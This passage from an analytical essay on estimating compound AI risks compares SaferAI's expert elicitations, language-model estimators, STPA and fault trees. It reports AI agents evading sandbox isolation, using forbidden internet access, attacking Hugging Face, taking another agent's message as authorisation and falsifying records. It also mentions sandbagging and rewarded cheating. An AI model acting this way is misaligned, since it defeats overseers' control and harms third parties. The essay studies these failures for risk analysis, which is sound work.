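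Only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, uses estimates from a panel of people. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of ability, give a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them after a workshop. For all nine models, Murray and colleagues also obtained estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert then looked for implausible values.

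The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage. The language model's stated reason for the reductions was that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages by leaving out some very large losses. Murray and colleagues recognise that this contributed to the decrease, so those two results are weak evidence about whether AI helps such attackers. They advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions, and the AI models they considered are now dated.

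The uncertainty is wide. In the ransomware model, the human experts' combined estimates are so skewed that the average increase in risk is above the 75th percentile. A small chance of very large losses therefore accounts for much of the expected damage. The range is even wider for more capable AI, and no single quantity explains most of the uncertainty.

### What the models assume about dependence

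An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, and multiplied the answers. They argue that the question needs to mention only the previous step, because failure at any step ends the attack. That is true if no step can succeed unless all the earlier ones have. Otherwise, the question has the same flaw as asking about the monitor while mentioning only the reviewer. The error may be small in practice, since an expert who knows the scenario probably imagines an attack in which everything has worked so far.

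The benchmarks account for some dependence too, because several steps are linked to the same benchmark and a more capable AI can make all of them more likely to succeed. The calculation also draws all its values from one expert at a time, which preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout.

The models also leave out other connections. If a step can succeed by either of two methods, the models treat the methods as independent, although one good defence might stop both. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the number of attackers should rise when attacks become more likely to succeed, but the models don't measure this connection. Suppose two cases are equally likely: 100 attackers who each have a 10% chance of success, or 300 who each have a 30% chance. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success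 gives 200 × 0.20 = 40 successful attacks, but the two cases actually produce 10 and 90, which average 50.

The methodology describes two remedies. If modellers know the shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, they can add it as a node that influences several steps. If not, they can use a copula to represent the connection without explaining it. SaferAI left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity. Including them would require estimating the strength of each connection, which adds questions to an already long list.

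All nine risk models may also share a common cause of error. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will every risk estimate that relies on them.

### Language models as estimators

SaferAI compared human experts' estimates with a language model's on the ransomware scenario. For probabilities, the language model's estimates differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the risk model multiplies the quantities. If three of them are halved, the total falls to one-eighth of its original value. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the language model's.

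The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the people did. This agreement may be weak evidence, since all five used the same language model, just as the refund company's agent and monitor share a base model. Asking several unrelated language models would give a better second opinion than simulating more experts with the same one.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested such panels on questions with known answers. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, so the two projects aren't entirely separate. The panels had to predict an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from the results of other agents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the average error on three benchmarks was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other results gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points. The panels' predictions were much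 worse when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, which suggests that the panels relied on prior knowledge of particular agents.

The ranges were less reliable than the best guesses. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. The benchmark test also covers only single success rates, so a panel that can predict how often one AI agent succeeds may still be poor at predicting how often two controls fail together.

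When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with language models, the models' estimates on one item differed systematically from the human ones. The written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous about what the estimator should take as given, a problem that matters for any question about dependence. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the condition and asked again, the estimates agreed. Testing a draft question on a language model could therefore help the refund company find ambiguous wording before its staff spend time on the question.

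### Overconfidence and disagreement

SaferAI's human experts differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually give a wider range than one whose estimate is close to it, unless they have good reason to think the group is wrong. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. The low scores suggest that some experts were overconfident or underconfident, but the scores don't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

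Some answers were also odd. One expert estimated a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently overlooking the earlier figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

To try to reduce overconfidence, the IDEA procedure has experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, and lets them choose how confident they are in the range. SaferAI added simple calibration exercises and had experienced forecasters question the experts' reasoning. It gave every expert equal weight in the results. The methodology's instructions for the language model include the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident." Nobody compared the results with and without these measures, so their effect in this study is unknown.

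Publishing experts' reasons helps even when their estimates remain far apart. In the workshop, some experts expected AI to bring in many new ransomware attackers, while others thought the main barriers were reputation and access to criminal networks, which AI would do little to lower. Because the report includes these reasons, readers can see what the disagreement is about and look for evidence on it, which they couldn't do from an average alone.

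### Experts compared with an ontology

Some of the reasons the experts gave involve interactions that the risk model leaves out. They pointed out that an attacker who gets further into a company's network makes recovery more expensive, so the damage depends on how well the earlier steps went. They also doubted that an AI model's coding ability still predicts its skill at negotiating a ransom, because newer training methods can improve one without the other. A reasoner could not derive either point from a graph that contains only the attack steps and the benchmarks.

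| | Risk graph with rules | Expert elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Applies a rule to every recorded pair | Limited to the questions people have time for |
| Repeatability | The same facts and rules give the same result | Answers vary with the people and the wording |
| Cost | High to build and maintain, low per query | High for every new set of questions |
| Audit trail | Facts and rules behind each conclusion | Written reasons, which may be incomplete |
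| Unrecorded interactions | Cannot name them | Can name them, but may miss them |

Even a very large panel provides little information about combinations of risks if it rates each risk separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. Those 24 risks form 276 pairs, and the separate ratings don't show which pairs are worse together.

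Time is the main constraint. Lorenz and Fritz put a typical three-round Delphi study at three to four months, and the SaferAI methodology estimates up to a month of part-time work per expert for a single risk model. The refund company needs far less, perhaps an afternoon with five people and a dozen questions. But it would still struggle to repeat the exercise after every software update, whereas it can rerun a query every night. Language models make the exercise easy to repeat, but their answers still need checking against people or data.

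SaferAI warns in its methodology that when a question is broken into smaller parts, experts may each imagine a different way for a step to happen, so that the combined estimates describe no coherent scenario. If one person pictures a photographed receipt and another an edited PDF, their answers about the agent and the monitor shouldn't be multiplied together. Clearly defining the type of forgery in the graph can prevent this, since everyone can use the same entry.

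### The graph as agenda and record

A risk graph can shorten an elicitation by showing which failures to ask about when estimating dependence. The company can reuse its query for what two failures have in common, then ask experts only about the pairs where the answer could change a decision. For the refund system, it would ask first about the agent and the monitor, then about the monitor and the reviewer.

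The answers can go back into the graph. The 46% estimate should have its own entry, with its condition, range, date and reasons, and links to the facts it relies on. As with stored STPA scenarios, a query can then find the estimate when one of those facts changes. Connections that experts judged negligible are also worth recording, because otherwise nobody can tell them apart from connections that no one considered.

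But showing experts a graph can also anchor them, pulling their judgement towards what is already there. They may discuss the strength of each link and never ask which links are missing. Murray and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they worry that reviewers who receive a finished model will stay too close to it. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then work towards agreement, which would cost more.

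SaferAI ran one small test of whether a reviewer would accept wrong numbers. The team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons for them, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. For example, the team had raised one estimate from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested about 60%, which is much closer to the original. However, the reviewer might have chosen a lower number without seeing the false one. Because the test had only one reviewer, who was warned in advance, it is weak evidence that reviewers resist anchoring. It also doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice a missing step or link, because the team changed only the numbers and the reasons.

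The refund company can reduce the danger by asking its experts how failures could interact before showing them the graph. Each expert would privately answer a question such as "What could make the agent, the monitor and the reviewer all fail on the same claim?" Afterwards, the organiser can ask about a few pairs that the graph doesn't link, so that the discussion isn't limited to the links already drawn.

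The company could also test whether the experts notice missing links by giving some of them a copy of the graph without the link from the reviewer's decisions to the threshold. If none of them asks how the company sets the threshold, their approval of the rest of the graph is poor evidence that no other links are missing.

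## Testing the methods against each other and against real incidents

A company can estimate how much its risk graph misses by comparing the graph with the results of another method or with the causes of a real incident. Either comparison can make a method look better than it is, depending on what people count.

### A classroom experiment

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst lists in a table how each part of a system can fail and what would follow.

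The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The students had two hours of training for each method and two hours for each analysis, and they wrote safety requirements for the software.

| Method | Average share of all reported requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
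|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first share "recall", but they calculated it from what the students reported, so a requirement that every group missed doesn't lower anyone's score. The three shares also add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no two groups reported the same requirement for the same system or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. The second explanation seems more likely, and in that case the figures don't measure overlap, which a company would want to know before paying for a second method.

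The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they may have stopped because they ran out of time. Dividing the average shares by the average times gives about 23% of the requirements per hour for STPA, 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. Most of STPA's lead over FMEA therefore came from its groups working longer.

The comparison is based on nine group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis. The formula for recall also does not penalize wrong or trivial requirements, and it does not count a fault tree's ability to show which events have to occur together. The experiment is modest evidence that beginners list more software requirements with STPA, but it provides little evidence about compound failures.

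Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a case study in which Leveson and colleagues analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes with STPA and compared the results with those of a standard aviation procedure, which includes fault trees, FMEA and a search for common causes. STPA identified hazards that the standard procedure had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. But Leveson developed STPA, and a comparison like this can't show how many hazards STPA itself missed.

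None of this work involved an AI risk ontology. The evaluations of AIRO, PHASE and the Siemens rules did not compare an ontology with STPA, FMEA or a fault tree on the same system. The Siemens study, for example, compared a reasoner with experts who applied the same rules. These studies do not show whether a risk graph would reveal anything that the older methods miss.

### A test against past incidents

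A company can run the missing comparison itself, using an incident with known causes as the answer sheet:

1. Copy the graph, the ontology, the rules and the saved queries as they stood on a date before the incident.
2. Have two people who haven't seen the graph read the incident records. Each lists the causal factors, the links between them, and the complete paths from the earliest cause to the harm. They settle their differences before anyone scores the graph.
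3. Have people who don't know what happened query the graph. Give them several possible losses to investigate, only one of which occurred.
4. Have other teams apply STPA or draw a fault tree, using documents from the same date and the same list of losses.
5. Have scorers compare each team's results with the answer sheet, without knowing which method produced them.

The third step is difficult if the incident was in the news. Small incidents and near misses at the company itself work better, provided that new employees or outside analysts can query the graph. If they use a language model, its training data should end before the incident. Otherwise it may repeat the outcome from its training data instead of deriving it from the graph.

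The scorers need to count factors, links and whole paths separately, because a graph can do well on one and badly on another. They also record false alarms and hours spent.

### Scoring an invented case

Suppose the refund company has lost money on false claims for several months, and the answer sheet contains one chain of eight factors:

| Factor | In the frozen graph? | Link to the next factor? |
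|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises many false alarms | Yes | Yes |
| The queue grows long | Yes | Yes |
| The reviewer approves claims without checking | Yes | No |
| The manager takes the approvals as proof of false alarms | No | No |
| The manager raises the threshold | Yes | No |
| The monitor raises no alarm on altered receipts | Yes | No |
| Forgers notice and send more of them | No | No |
| False payments rise sharply | Yes | |

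The graph contains 6 of the 8 factors (75%) but only 2 of the 7 links (29%), and it has no complete path. A query that starts from the false alarms would stop at the careless reviewer, before reaching the threshold. A manager who heard only the 75% figure might wrongly conclude that the graph had nearly predicted the loss.

Missing factors limit the score for links, because each factor missing from the middle of a chain removes the links on both sides of it. This graph could therefore have contained at most three of the seven links. Paths are even harder to capture in full. If a graph had an 80% chance of containing each link, independently of the others, it would contain all seven only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

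Scorers should decide in advance how to treat links that skip a step. For example, the frozen graph might link the missed alarms directly to the false payments and leave out the forgers' reaction. That link is true, but the company couldn't have used it to predict that the losses would grow.

Without a count of false alarms, the best strategy would be to link every factor to every other. Eight factors allow 56 links if direction matters, and a graph with all 56 would contain the seven correct ones. However, a path that played no part in this incident isn't necessarily wrong, since it may lead to a loss that hasn't happened yet. Someone who knows the system therefore has to judge which paths are possible. If the queries return 20 paths and 6 of them run through a component the company no longer uses, the false-alarm rate is 30%.

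The hours should include building the graph, keeping it up to date, querying it and sorting the results. A graph will usually look labor-intensive in a single test because most of the work comes before the first query. A company that expects to rerun its queries after every software update should spread those initial hours over all of the runs.

Recording why each item was missing also helps. Perhaps nobody knew it, or somebody knew but never entered it. The facts may have been there without a rule to connect them, or the rule may have worked but nobody ran the query. In the invented case, the manager knew how the company set the threshold, so an interview would have supplied the missing belief, but a better reasoner would not have.

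One incident is not enough to judge a method. Even if the seven links were independent, a score of 2 out of 7 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 71% for the true rate. The company needs several incidents before it can say much about the difference between two methods.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions, and many attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

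This had several causes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the isolation was weaker than it seemed, the tests ran without many of the safeguards that protect the company's public products, and the agents could share their discoveries. The tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

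This incident shows all four kinds of compound failure. Weak isolation, missing safeguards and communication between agents were joint conditions. The common cause was an internal service for installing software, which the agents used to reach both each other and the internet, so two barriers that might look independent on a diagram relied on the same service. Errors also spread from agent to agent. One agent hesitated over whether it was allowed to attack, then accepted another agent's message to go ahead as authorisation. As for feedback, OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded some complex cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat again.

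The methods would probably have found different parts of this incident. If someone had recorded that both barriers depended on the shared service, a query for controls with a common dependency would have returned them. A fault tree could have shown how much depended on isolation once the other safeguards were off. STPA would have been more likely to lead an analyst to ask what the agents believed. Many of them already had an answer that would have passed, but kept going because they wrongly thought the scoring system would check how they had obtained it. In STPA terms, they had a wrong process model, which an analyst would have found only by treating the agents under test as controllers.

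### Choosing the freeze date

In the Hugging Face case, the test result would depend heavily on the freeze date, because signs of trouble appeared long before the attack. OpenAI's timeline dates the first message between agents to 12 May, and an internal team noticed message-board use and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

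| Freeze date | What the graph could contain | What the test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | The design of the tests and the service that the agents share | Whether a method finds the danger from the design alone |
| 28 June | Also the late-May observations and the June alert | Whether a method connects separate warnings |
| 6 July | Also an outage of the shared service and the first repairs | Whether anyone asks what the repairs leave in place |

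The latest date gives the easiest test, so a high score on it would be the least impressive. The test is still useful because it shows what went wrong in the early July response. The security team closed one known route and later rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But the leaders of the response did not know how significant the communication between agents was, and the agents soon built another board. A graph linking the late-May observation to the shared service could have shown the leaders the significance of that communication, if they had thought to query it.

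### Hindsight and incomplete records

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. That may well be right, but the signals everybody now remembers are the ones that preceded the attack. Judging how clear the June alert was would require knowing how many similar alerts the staff received that month and how many came to nothing. A fair test would be to mix the alert with the others and ask analysts who don't know the outcome which ones they would escalate. If they pick it along with forty others, the warning was less clear than it looks now.

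The tools can also introduce hindsight. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company used lessons from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this type of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the company has partly tested it on the case it was tuned for. Another result is more useful for the answer sheet. In an evaluation after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which is direct evidence that the missing safeguards mattered.

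The two investigations partly disagree about motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly about learning how the scoring worked, not stealing answers. The two motives can coexist, but a scorer still has to decide whether a graph that contains "agents search for answers" gets credit for the right factor.

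Few AI incidents have records this good, and even these have gaps. METR's investigators looked almost entirely at one week in July and did not cover the training that produced the behaviour. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity from that week. Agents had falsified records, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators also relied on AI agents of doubtful reliability to read most of the material. The Decoder reports that METR would want a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address the causes.

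Most incidents are recorded only in a few news reports. A database that assigns one primary cause to each incident can't supply an answer sheet for links. If the evidence for a link is weak, scorers can mark it as uncertain and give the result as a range. In the refund case, suppose that two of the seven links rest on one person's memory and that the graph contains neither of them. The score is 2 out of 7 (29%) if those links are real and 2 out of 5 (40%) if they aren't.

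### When the cause belongs to the group

Unlike a real incident, a failure in an experiment can be repeated until its causes become clearer. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had AI agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. A missed case was fatal and treatment was expensive, and no program could meet both the safety goal and the budget. In some runs, one agent did all the work, and in others, a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all built on the same model. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

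The teams usually produced less safe programs than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The agents in a team tended to stick to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than the basic team, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

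The explanation worked less well on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation. On this task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. All five came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently. Hindsight may have biased the results here too, because the language model that classified the agents' behaviour was given the outcome of each run, although it had to support every classification with a quotation.

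This hazard is hard to represent in a risk graph because it doesn't belong to any individual agent. The graph could list all nine agents, their tasks and their shared model, and score 100% on components, but still have nowhere to record that nobody is responsible for the whole system. If the graph records who is responsible for what, the company can query it for missing links, in this case system-wide safety goals that no agent is responsible for. That query would flag the basic team.

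But some arrangements that didn't work would also pass the same query. In one, the researchers told every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In others, reviewers checked each part for safety. Neither approach reliably closed the gap on the sepsis task. The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety specification with a single safety lead who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. The graph therefore must record who has the authority to change each part, and whether one agent holds the responsibility or eight share it.

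The specification seems to have worked through a different path. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only 6% of its benefit, and the researchers infer that it made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. An answer sheet for this experiment would need to include both paths.

These results would also be a good test of the other methods. Before reading them, an STPA team and a fault-tree team could each predict which arrangements would close the gap. The repeated runs would then show how often each prediction held, whereas an incident can show only that a failure was possible.

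### Outages that looked connected

A test also needs events that seem linked but may not be. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had technical problems within a short time. In the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

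A graph could easily connect the five outages anyway. All five organisations install security patches, so a rule that anything two organisations share can make them fail together would lead the reasoner to link all ten pairs. A longer path could run through AI, with AI tools finding software flaws, organisations hurrying to patch them, and the hurried patches causing new faults. The Associated Press describes this as a general danger, but that does not mean it caused these five outages.

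A cluster of outages can arise by chance. Suppose that prominent outages occur independently, at an average rate of one a week. The probability of five or more in a particular week is about 0.4%, but the probability of at least one such week in a year is about 17%, and people notice that week and overlook the ordinary ones. The rate here is invented, and the probabilities depend heavily on it.

In the test, analysts would query a graph frozen on 10 November and report which of the five organisations' systems could fail together, and why. An analyst may be right that the same faulty patch could make two systems fail, even if that didn't happen, but the published evidence doesn't support a claim that the same patch caused both outages. Scorers should mark such a claim as unsupported instead of false, because a statement made within days of an outage can't rule out a link that nobody has found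 yet. To count false paths reliably, the company needs older clusters in which each organisation has since published the cause of its own outage.

The answer sheet also needs a date. The Associated Press story of 19 November opens with email, banking and flight disruptions. By 25 November, Grantham-Philips and colleagues had added a cyberattack that breached an unclassified system at the CIA. Treating the later list as one cluster would mix a known attack with outages that showed no sign of one.

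### Shared weaknesses that stay hidden

Systems can also share a weakness without visible signs. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on this problem, *The AI Resilience Challenge*, on 23 November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report distinguishes *concentration risk*, where many organisations depend on the same supplier or infrastructure, from *correlation risk*, where different systems make similar mistakes because they rely on similar data, assumptions or decision rules.

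A query can find concentration in a risk graph, such as the refund company's shared base model. Correlation is harder to find, because two models from different companies may misread the same receipts without sharing a node.

The report is better evidence that such weaknesses are plausible than that they are common. It draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and does not measure how often systems fail together. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the report's four risk zones are conceptual and have no failure probabilities. The Swiss magazine also reports that correlated errors may surface only when complaints, insurance claims or legal disputes accumulate at several companies. Test incidents taken from news about sudden breakdowns would therefore leave out this type of failure, which graphs are most likely to miss.

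Other combinations have not yet caused an incident to test the methods against. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that AI is becoming essential to running power grids and communications networks, while AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications. A graph can record that loop, but there is no past failure of this kind to score it against.

Deliberate trials can fill part of this gap. According to Netzwoche, the university recommends that companies test whether they can overrule AI decisions during a disruption, switch to another system, or continue without AI. The refund company could also give the same 100 altered receipts to its agent and to a monitor from another supplier. If each misses 10 and their errors are independent, they should both miss about one of the same receipts. If they both miss the same eight, they share a weakness that the company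 could not have found from a list of suppliers.
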